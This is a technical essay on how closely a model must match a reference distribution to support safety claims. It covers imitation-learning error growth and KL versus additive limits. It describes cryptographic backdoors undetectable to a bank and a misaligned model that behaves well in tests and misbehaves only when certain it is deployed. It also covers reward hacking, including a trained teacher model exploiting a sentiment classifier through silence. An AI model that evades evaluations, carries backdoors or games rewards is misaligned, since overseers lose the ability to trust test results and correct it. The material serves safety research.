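The middle step is the transfer inequality. The outer steps use the fact that if h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. (The original has ½ in front of its divergence, which is twice the advantage.)

Suppose newsletters make up 20 per cent of everyone's mail, and existing users consider them spam but a new user wants to read them. The mail is identical, so ε is zero. A filter that was perfect for the existing users is wrong on 20 per cent of the new user's mail, and λ is 0.20. Ben-David and colleagues can estimate ε from unlabelled mail, but λ depends on what both groups consider spam, and they assume that λ is small. A tester who shows only that test inputs resemble deployment inputs similarly assumes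 that the same input is about as harmful in deployment as in testing. However, an identical request to delete a file may be harmless in a sandbox and disastrous on a customer's server.

### When the class leaves out the harm test

Suppose the discriminator class for the medical answers contains only tests of length and tone. The imitating model matches the staff on both to within 0.001, but it gets the dose wrong in 20 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.1 per cent for the staff. Its low epsilon is accurate but doesn't show whether the doses are right. Adding a discriminator that checks doses fixes this and raises the measured advantage to 0.199.

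Sometimes nobody can add the harm test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest firm could hide a backdoor in the classifier. Anyone with a secret key could then get whatever decision they wanted by slightly altering an application, and no feasible test could reveal the backdoor to someone without the key. One version of the result covers any classifier, but assumes the bank can only query it. Another holds even if the bank can see every parameter and all the training data, but covers only certain simple types of model.

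Here, each sample is a whole classifier. P produces honestly trained classifiers, and Q produces backdoored ones. Every efficient discriminator without the key has an advantage close to zero. The harm test, which checks whether a key holder can control the classifier, has an advantage of 1, but the bank can't run it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has a slightly altered version that flips the classifier's decision.

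Goldwasser and colleagues' result concerns a trainer who intends to deceive, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such backdoors. It does rule out the general claim that a system is safe if it passes every feasible test. They recommend more work on defences that don't depend on detecting backdoors, such as controlling the random numbers used in training or adding noise to inputs. However, a dishonest trainer who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves related limits for evaluators who can only query a model.

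### Harm concentrated on a small group

A tolerance limits the total error but leaves open who bears it. Let a group G make up a share m of the samples under both P and Q, and let the class contain the discriminator "harmful, and involving a member of G". Its rate under each distribution is m times the harm rate within the group, so dividing the transfer inequality by m gives

$$\Pr_Q[H=1\mid G]\ \le\ \Pr_P[H=1\mid G]+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

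| Group's share of samples | Largest rise in its harm rate when ε = 0.01 | Tolerance that limits the rise to 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10 points | 0.001 |
| 2% | 50 points | 0.0002 |
| 1% or less | no limit | 0.0001 or less |

If the class contains only the overall harm test, even these limits fail, because an improvement for most people can offset serious harm to a few. Suppose the staff give dangerous advice in 2 per cent of answers to every group. The model never gives such advice to 98 per cent of customers but always gives it to the other 2 per cent, who write in a language it handles badly. Both have an overall rate of 2 per cent, so the harm test has an advantage of zero.

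Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a loan classifier with a low overall error but a high error on a minority. The minority makes up 10 per cent of applicants, and 40 per cent of its members would repay. The classifier refuses all of them and classifies 99 per cent of the other applicants correctly, so its overall error is about 5 per cent. A discriminator that looks only at the minority's approvals would detect the problem. The same reasoning applies to harms of different severity. They point out that a self-driving car's detector with an error of 1 per cent may make all its mistakes on large obstructions, if those are rare enough, so they would add a discriminator for large obstructions.

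Dwork and colleagues show what a predictor must satisfy when the class contains a test for every group on a list. If the tests have no access to the individual predictions, the predictor must be multi-accurate, meaning that its average prediction is about right within each group. If they can also use the predictions, the predictor must be multi-calibrated. For example, among the members of a group to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of survival, about 30 per cent survive.

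The protection covers only the groups that someone listed, and smaller groups need a smaller tolerance. A group that makes up a tiny share of the test data can also make up nearly all of one person's experience. In an example by Srivastava, testers of a self-driving car rarely see snow, but a driver in a snowy region sees it on almost every trip.

### Users who search for failures

The harm rates so far are averages over ordinary use. Suppose an odd phrase makes a model give out dangerous instructions, and the phrase appears in one conversation in a million, both in tests and in deployment. The test conversations can match deployment perfectly, with an epsilon of zero. Then someone finds the phrase after weeks of searching and posts it online. If one conversation in a thousand now contains it, the harm rate is a thousand times higher because P has changed, even though the tests were accurate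 for the original P.

One reply is to require the tests to match a second reference distribution as well, made up of conversations with people who are trying to break the model. This helps against familiar attacks, but attackers adapt to each new model, so attacks on the previous one are an imperfect reference. The developer needs to support the claim that nobody with a given amount of time and skill can find a harmful input. That requires a search for the worst input, which no amount of sampling from ordinary traffic can replace. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, forecasts how OpenAI's models would behave by replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and it also describes traditional evaluations as crucial for stress-testing and rare risks.

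### An unsafe reference

An imitator that matches its demonstrator also reproduces the demonstrator's faults. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended), in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns of real traffic. A perfect imitator of GPT-5.4 would do so at the same rate on that traffic.

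If the demonstrator's harm rate is 5 per cent and the tolerance is 0.01, the imitator's rate must be between 4 and 6 per cent to pass. An imitator that never caused harm would fail, because the harm test would distinguish it from the demonstrator with an advantage of 0.05. A developer can avoid this by removing harmful samples from the reference before the comparison. The filtered reference then contains none of the harms the developer has a test for, so an imitator that passes causes those harms in at most 1 per cent of samples. It may still reproduce harms that the filter misses.

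### Certainty behind a small advantage

Even when the harm test belongs to the class, the reference is safe and nobody is searching for failures, a tolerance of 0.01 allows two different situations. In one, 1 per cent of deployment inputs have a feature that no test input has, such as a payment that really clears at a bank, and everything else is identical. In the other, the only difference is that 50.5 per cent of messages start with a lower-case letter in deployment, compared with 49.5 per cent in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of deployment inputs and avoids misbehaving in tests as far as it can.

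| | 1% of deployment inputs recognisable with certainty | Slight difference in how messages start |
|---|---|---|
| Largest advantage | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| AUROC | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Misbehaviour rate in tests | 0 | 0.98% |
| Chance of a clean record in 1,000 tests | 100% | about 1 in 19,000 |

If test messages differ from real ones only in how often they start with a lower-case letter, a model trying to misbehave only in real use can do no better than misbehave on some of the messages that start with one, which are nearly as common in tests. But if the model can recognise some real inputs with certainty, it can misbehave on those alone, and no number of tests will reveal it.

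We can see the difference by plotting a discriminator's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of deployment inputs that it flags as deployment, and the false-positive rate is the share of test inputs that it flags by mistake. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates, and varying the cut-off traces a curve (AUROC is the area under it). If a model misbehaves exactly when it flags an input, the true-positive rate is its misbehaviour rate in deployment and the false-positive rate is its misbehaviour rate in tests. The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Limiting the advantage constrains the model only weakly at the far left of the curve, where it misbehaves in almost no tests.

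*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in security research, for attacks that guess whether a person's record was in a model's training data. It compares two attacks, one that is certain about 0.1 per cent of people and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. A real attack that Carlini and colleagues tested was right 60 per cent of the time but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate.

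For test conversations, how low the false-positive rate must be depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of tests has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over 1,000 of them, and one that misbehaves in 0.01 per cent has a 90 per cent chance. An evaluator with 1,000 tests needs to know what share of deployment the model can recognise while mistaking no more than 0.1 per cent of tests for deployment. An AUROC does not give that share. Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts, so a single mistake gives a false-positive rate of 0.24 per cent, which is already above that limit.

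A 2026 forum post, *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, describes how a misaligned model that plans ahead could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is sure that its situation is real. It would pass every test without ever recognising one, even if it could identify only 1 per cent of high-stakes deployments. A commenter objects that measuring whether models think they are in deployment could give false confidence, because a model might act on something else, such as whether its actions could get past a monitor. This is a good reason to define the class of discriminators by what the model can compute, since its answer to "is this a test?" is the output of only one discriminator.

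The inputs that a model can recognise as real may also be the most dangerous ones. Vojta, in *If this were a test, how much would it cost*, argues that a model with wide access to a laboratory's internal research, or to the open internet during a cyber operation, could infer that nobody would pay to fake so much consistent detail. Cutting off internet access only in high-stakes tests makes this worse, because the model can then infer from having access that it is deployed. Testers can restrict information equally in tests and deployment, or build tests from real tasks that the organisation does anyway. Vojta thinks these measures are worth trying but doubts that they solve the problem, since the most important tasks tend to need the most information.

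An evaluator can also limit the curve itself, such as by requiring that no discriminator in the class flag more than 0.1 per cent of deployment inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. The lower-case letters would pass this requirement. The test conversations would fail it despite their advantage of 0.01, because 1 per cent of deployment inputs can be recognised with certainty.

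## How does a small error grow over many uses and long interactions?

A customer-service model may send a million messages a year, and a coding agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. A tolerance that holds for one message or action gives a weaker guarantee for all of them together. How much the guarantee weakens depends on whether early outputs change later inputs.

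### Independent samples

Suppose a discriminator receives n independent samples, either all real or all generated, and no discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε on one sample. We can bound the advantage on all n samples by starting with n real samples and replacing them with generated ones, one at a time. Let Sᵢ be the list after i replacements, so S₀ is all real and Sₙ is all generated.

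Neighbouring lists differ in a single sample. If a discriminator could separate two neighbours with an advantage above ε, we could fix the other n − 1 samples at the values that suit it best. That would leave a discriminator of single samples with an advantage above ε, which contradicts the assumption. The n replacements therefore add up to at most

$$\big|\Pr_{S_0}[D=1]-\Pr_{S_n}[D=1]\big|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\Pr_{S_{i-1}}[D=1]-\Pr_{S_i}[D=1]\big|\ \le\ n\varepsilon$$

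When ε bounds the total variation distance, a slightly better bound is available. P and Q then share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so we can draw a real and a generated sample together in such a way that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. If we make each replacement like this, the whole list stays unchanged with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and no discriminator can detect a change that didn't happen. Hence

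$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n,Q^n)\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\ \le\ n\varepsilon$$

For an ε of 0.001, the limit is 0.095 for 100 samples, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.993 for 5,000.

A discriminator can reach this limit for some kinds of difference but not others. Both of the earlier sets of test messages give an advantage of 0.01 with one sample. The first set lacks a feature that marks a few deployment inputs with certainty, and with 100 samples the best advantage is 0.63, which equals the limit. The second set differs slightly from deployment in how often messages start with a lower-case letter, and with 100 samples the best advantage is only about 0.08. Reaching 0.68 in that case takes about 10,000 samples.

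Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, describe the same gap with a slightly biased coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to detect and not 1/ε. The squared Hellinger distance predicts the right number in both cases:

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2$$

A discriminator needs on the order of 1/d_H² samples to gain a sizeable advantage, where d_H is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. The value of d_H² is about 0.005 for the feature that never occurs in tests and 0.00005 for the lower-case letters, so detecting the letters takes about a hundred times as many samples. This matters because a model that remembers earlier messages can combine weak hints from them about whether it is in a test.

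Steinberger and Zhang (2026) give an even simpler example in *Products of Distinguisher Hulls*. A coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time are at a total variation distance of ½, as are a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin. A second toss leaves the distance at ½ for the first pair but raises it to ¾ for the second, the most the bound allows. Steinberger and Zhang therefore work with every achievable combination of true-positive and false-positive rates, not just the largest advantage.

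When discriminators have limited size, the replacement argument still gives a bound of nε, because a circuit can have the other n − 1 samples built in. The sharper bound is harder to prove, and known proofs need a small extra error term and apply to somewhat smaller circuits. Marcussen and colleagues replace each distribution with a stand-in that no circuit of size s can tell from the original with an advantage above δ. On n samples, the best advantage of size-s circuits is then at most the total variation distance between n samples from each stand-in, plus 2nδ. Circuits of size about sn/δ⁶ can come within 2nδ of that distance, and Dwork and Tankala later reduced the δ⁶ to δ².

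A short list of tests may not satisfy the assumption behind the replacement argument. The generator that replays stored conversations passes every test of tone, but duplicates reveal it in a large enough batch. If we fix all but one conversation in the batch, the duplicate check becomes a test of whether the remaining conversation matches any of the fixed ones. A class of only tone tests doesn't contain that test, so nε does not limit what the batch reveals.

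### When early outputs change later inputs

A model might learn to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which show the road almost entirely from the middle of the lane. If the model steers slightly wrong once, it ends up nearer the verge, where the view is unlike anything in its training data. Its next action is less reliable, which may take it further off course. Even a tiny error rate on the recordings is therefore little evidence of how the model drives near the verge.

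Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the rate at which the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{imitator})\ \le\ J(\text{demonstrator})+T^2\varepsilon$$

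The chance that the imitator ever leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. After that, its behaviour is unknown, so it may incur the maximum loss at each of up to T steps. The expected loss from leaving the path is therefore at most T²ε times the maximum loss per step.

The square appears only if harm accumulates from step to step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, in which the extra cost is of order RTε, where R is the largest possible total cost of a task. For a harm that either happens during a task or doesn't, R is 1, and the probability of harm rises by at most Tε, which is no worse than for T independent samples.

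The quadratic growth can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recount an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

For example, suppose a model has to copy one bit for 500 steps, with an error probability ε of 0.001 at each step. It outputs 0.5 wrong bits on average if it always sees the correct previous bit, but 92 if it sees its own previous output, because a wrong bit then stays wrong until another mistake flips it back.

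The bound is much lower if mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. Their proof is again a replacement argument, which starts with the demonstrator acting throughout and hands over one more step to the imitator at a time. Each handover adds at most u to the total cost when the two would act differently. If a driver can always steer back within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one wrong turn ruins the rest of the journey, and the bound is then T²ε again.

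The theorem's second condition is that ε must be the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the demonstrator. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, and retrains the imitator on all the answers so far. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

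### An agent with 500 steps per task

Suppose an agent imitates a careful engineer, each task takes 500 steps, and ε is 0.001 per step. The table shows how much harm the agent can add beyond what the engineer would have caused.

| Largest expected increase | One task | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a yes-or-no harm | 0.5 | 500 |
| Costly steps, if the agent never recovers | 250 | 250,000 |
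| Costly steps, if each mistake costs at most 5 steps | 2.5 | 2,500 |

The last row requires the error rate of 0.001 to hold in the situations the agent itself reaches. None of the rows requires the tasks to be independent, because expected numbers add up either way.

If the chance of a first departure is exactly 0.001 at every step, the probability that a task contains a departure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.39. The number of bad steps without recovery falls from 250 to 107. But if the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all thousand without a departure is about 10⁻²¹⁷. An ε of 0.001 per step therefore can't support a claim that nothing will go wrong in a thousand tasks, unless the developer has another reason to think departures are harmless. To keep the expected number of tasks with a departure below one, ε would have to be 0.000002.

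### When longer tasks do no extra damage

Foster and colleagues found conditions under which a model can learn to imitate longer tasks without more demonstrations. The total penalty over a task must have a fixed limit, the same model must act at every step, and some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. The developer must also train the model with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models. Summed over a task, this loss measures the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. Training therefore fits the model to whole tasks, and the error per task shrinks as the number of demonstrated tasks grows, regardless of their length.

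This is consistent with the older theorem, because someone who knows only the error rate per step still can't improve on the quadratic bound. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse as tasks got longer. Results on text generation were similar but less clear.

The condition most likely to fail is that some setting of the model reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Anyone training a model to imitate people should expect it to fail, since there is no reason to think any setting reproduces a person exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if the best available setting has a small squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator, next-token training can end at a setting where that distance is larger by a factor of order T, the number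 of steps. With 500 steps, a distance of 0.0001 could become about 0.05, ignoring constants. Every training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in principle but take too much computation.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants to match a flawless expert but has only recordings in which a share η of the actions is noise. For a task of T steps, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with T once η exceeds roughly 1/T, which is 0.2 per cent for 500 steps. If the learner can instead act for itself and ask the noisy expert about each situation it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. A small epsilon measured against noisy recordings is a weak result, because at a noise level of 0.2 per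 cent even a perfect copy of the noisy demonstrator would make at least one mistake in 63 per cent of 500-step tasks.

### When actions are continuous

All these bounds count how often the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator. That works for words and mouse clicks but not for a steering angle, which an imitator almost never matches exactly. Its error rate by this count is 1, and at best its average distance from the demonstrator's action is small.

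*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small distances can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is. The corrections that steady one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of the demonstrator. In a simulation of a similar system, doing nothing and acting at random both eventually did better than every learned policy.

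The theorem applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it need not hold for more complicated policies, or for simple ones if the demonstrations are varied enough. A popular remedy is action chunking, in which a robot plans several actions at once and carries them out without new observations. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors can grow as 2^T without chunks, while chunks of k actions limit the growth to the order of (k+1)^(T/k), provided the policy fits the demonstrator over the whole chunk. For 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300. A policy that chooses each action from an older state does equally well, so the benefit comes from using older information,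 not from planning ahead.

Rounding actions to a fixed set makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a lower bound of order T times the sum of the learning error and the rounding error, so more data can't remove the part due to rounding.

### Tasks that never restart

Most of this theory assumes that the learner can start over after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. They prove that events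 that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts.

In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. The method relies on the true demonstrator being among the candidate models and on someone being available to help.

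### Per token, per step or per deployment

An epsilon of 0.001 can give very different guarantees, depending on the unit it applies to. Suppose a task has 500 steps of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total. The table gives the upper limit 1 − (1 − ε)^m, where m is the number of units. This assumes ε limits the total variation distance for each unit, whatever came before it.

| ε = 0.001 for each | Limit for one task | Limit for 1,000 tasks |
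|---|---|---|
| Token | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| Step | 0.39 | practically 1 |
| Task | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Deployment of 1,000 tasks | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A limit of 1 provides no guarantee, but it doesn't imply that failure is likely. Differences may be of the slow kind, like the lower-case letters, and agents may recover from their mistakes. Errors also tend to cluster. An average error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 tasks with 500,000 steps in total means 500 wrong steps, which could all fall in one task or be spread over 500. They could therefore affect anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent of tasks, and only data on whole tasks can narrow that range.

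A tolerance for a longer unit also covers the shorter units within it at the same epsilon, provided the discriminator class is rich enough. For example, a tolerance for conversations covers each message if the class includes discriminators that ignore everything except that message. Extending a tolerance from a shorter unit to a longer one multiplies epsilon by up to the number of shorter units, and it requires the tolerance to hold after the model's own earlier outputs. The next-token theorem, for instance, covers a window of k tokens that follows real text. A safety claim should therefore state the unit and whether the text or actions before it came from the reference distribution or from the model.

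## Which measure of closeness protects against rare catastrophes?

Suppose a trusted engineer would accidentally wipe a company's backups in one task out of a billion, and a model takes over the work. The model is indistinguishable from the engineer within an epsilon of 0.001 for whole tasks, and the discriminator class contains a check for wiped backups. By the transfer inequality, the model may wipe the backups in about one task in a thousand, a million times as often as the engineer. An additive tolerance works well for harms that the reference causes fairly often. When the reference almost never causes the harm, nearly all of the permitted rate comes from epsilon, so epsilon must be about as small as the rate the company can accept.

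### Differences, average ratios and largest ratios

Limits on ratios of probabilities behave differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of such a ratio. From Q to P it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. A multiplicative tolerance c limits the ratio itself, so that Q(A) ≤ c·P(A) for every event A. With c = 2, the model may wipe the backups in at most two tasks per billion.

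To find out what a KL limit permits, sort all outcomes into two groups, "backups wiped" and everything else. Grouping outcomes cannot increase the divergence. If a wipe has probability p under P and q under Q, then

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

For p = 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 0.1 nats, the largest possible q is 0.0068. The first term is then 0.0068 × ln(6,800,000), or 0.107, and the second is −0.007. So the model could wipe the backups in 0.68 per cent of tasks, nearly seven million times as often as the engineer, and still meet the limit. The logarithm reduces that ratio to 15.7, and the average counts it only in the 0.68 per cent of tasks where a wipe happens. A safer reference helps little. If the engineer's rate were one in a trillion, the model could still wipe the backups in 0.47 per cent of tasks.

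The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because KL(P‖Q) weights the ratios by P. P hardly ever produces a wipe, so a limit of 0.1 nats on KL(P‖Q) allows q to reach 9.5 per cent. If the engineer never wipes backups, KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever the model has any chance of wiping them, while the limit on KL(P‖Q) still allows 9.5 per cent. Next-token training uses samples from P, so it minimises KL(P‖Q), the less protective direction.

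| Limit | Highest rate if P's rate is one in a billion | Highest rate if P's rate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Additive tolerance of 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| KL(P‖Q) of 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| KL(Q‖P) of 0.1 nats | 0.68% | 0 |
| Multiplicative tolerance of 2 | 2 in a billion | 0 |

The table is not a general ranking, because these limits are not equally strict in other respects. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows an advantage of up to about 0.22, far more than 0.001. Holding the wipe rate to one in a thousand requires a KL(Q‖P) limit of 0.013 nats, and holding it to two in a billion requires 0.0000000004 nats. A multiplicative tolerance of 2 is weak against common harms, because it would let a harm rate of 5 per cent double to 10 per cent, and it allows an advantage of up to 0.5. A developer who worries about both common and rare harms needs both an additive limit and a multiplicative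 one.

### A conservative imitator

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for tasks that never restart, and it comes close to a multiplicative guarantee. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, θ. It updates the weights of the candidate models by Bayes' rule, based on how well each predicted the actions the demonstrator chose. It then ranks them by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

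Suppose two candidate models of the demonstrator remain. Under the first, the demonstrator repairs a fault with probability 0.6, restarts the server with probability 0.4 and never wipes the backups. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator repairs with probability 0.5, restarts with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. It never wipes the backups on its own, because one plausible model gives that action probability zero.

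As long as the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's own probability of that action, so every action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. This multiplicative tolerance is 1.2 in the example and approaches 1 as the candidates come to agree.

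Over many steps these ratios multiply, and the product can become large if the imitator asks often. Cohen and colleagues can limit how often it asks on average, but a particular bad event might be one in which it asks for unusually long. Their theorem for long histories is therefore weaker. For a bad event B within the first t steps, it gives

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B\cap E)\ \le\ \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)}-3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}},\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

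Here E is the event that the true demonstrator always remains a candidate, |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, and w is the true demonstrator's initial weight.

The bound falls to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, but extremely slowly. The proof implies that it drops below 1 only when P_dem(B) is smaller than exp(−(t²s)^{1/3}). Even in a very easy case, with one step, two actions, a starting weight of ½ and an α of 0.0005, the event would have to be rarer than 10^−4284. So the theorem gives no protection against an event with a probability of one in a billion. It does protect against events that the demonstrator would never cause, whose probability stays at zero while E holds.

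E holds with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the restaurant example from the previous section, α was 10⁻¹⁴ and there were about half a million candidates. If all of them started with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the true one was at most about five in a billion. A smaller α makes the imitator ask more often. The theorem on queries limits the expected sum of θ³ over all time to s, which grows eightfold when α is halved. In the restaurant example s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked only a few hundred times. A small α may therefore require only a modest number of queries in practice, though the theory does not show this.

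### Why a KL limit to an imitator can fail

An imitator that errs at random is unlikely to put its whole tolerance into the worst possible event. A model trained by reinforcement learning to earn a high score from a reward function will do so if that event scores well. Developers usually restrain the model by penalising the KL divergence from it to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how this penalty can fail when the base model merely imitates people the developers trust.

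KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, as a distance would. Suppose the base model wipes backups in 5 per cent of tasks, the trusted people never do but otherwise behave the same way, and the trained model behaves exactly like the base model. The divergence from the people to the base model is only 0.05 nats and the divergence from the trained model to the base model is zero, but the divergence from the trained model to the people is infinite.

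Their main theorem concerns unprecedented situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One such pattern is "behave like these people until event E first happens, then maximise the reward". Until E happens, no data can count against this pattern, so it keeps its original share of the imitator's belief. If the extra rule took 20 bits to specify, that share would be about one in a million, and a trained model could switch to the pattern while diverging from the imitator by only about 14 nats. The bound doesn't depend on the amount of human data. As data accumulates, simple events stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

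Budgets of this size are very large for the backup example, where a model allowed 20 nats per task could wipe the backups in 97 per cent of tasks.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B as the base language model. The trained model played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of the budget to start the silence and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as the judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat model's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

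In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies did not fall, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token. They concede that current models were too weak to show the exact failure they had theorised. The empty replies were simple and well rewarded, but they reflected a quirk of the classifier and were far from catastrophic.

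They still prefer KL to total variation. If developers limit only the total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely than under the base model are those that maximise expected reward, even when the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. The optimiser can move probability from any other action to the best-scoring one, however unlikely that action was before. With a tolerance of 0.001, it could add the full 0.001 to the probability of wiping backups. A limit on KL(Q‖P) at least stops the optimiser from giving any probability to events that had none under the base model.

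The proposed remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base. This imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any model within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it for language models, and the trained model would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

A modest KL divergence can also allow a large increase in rare failures. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers reward hacking on tasks where an automatic checker accepts or rejects answers. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so accepted answers keep their relative odds. Suppose the checker accepts 2 per cent of the base model's answers to a question, and one in a hundred of those accepted answers is a hack. If training raises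 acceptance to 90 per cent, hacks remain 1 per cent of accepted answers but rise from 0.02 to 0.9 per cent of all answers, with a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL limit keeps the hacking rate low only if the base model's rate and the divergence are both small. A stronger penalty isn't always a solution. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), often no penalty strength stopped the hacking without also preventing the improvement the developers wanted.

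### Sampling only where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to trust any one model. Their algorithm uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output y, and works out how probable each of the k models finds y. It accepts y with probability

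$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and otherwise tries again. After R failed rounds it abstains.

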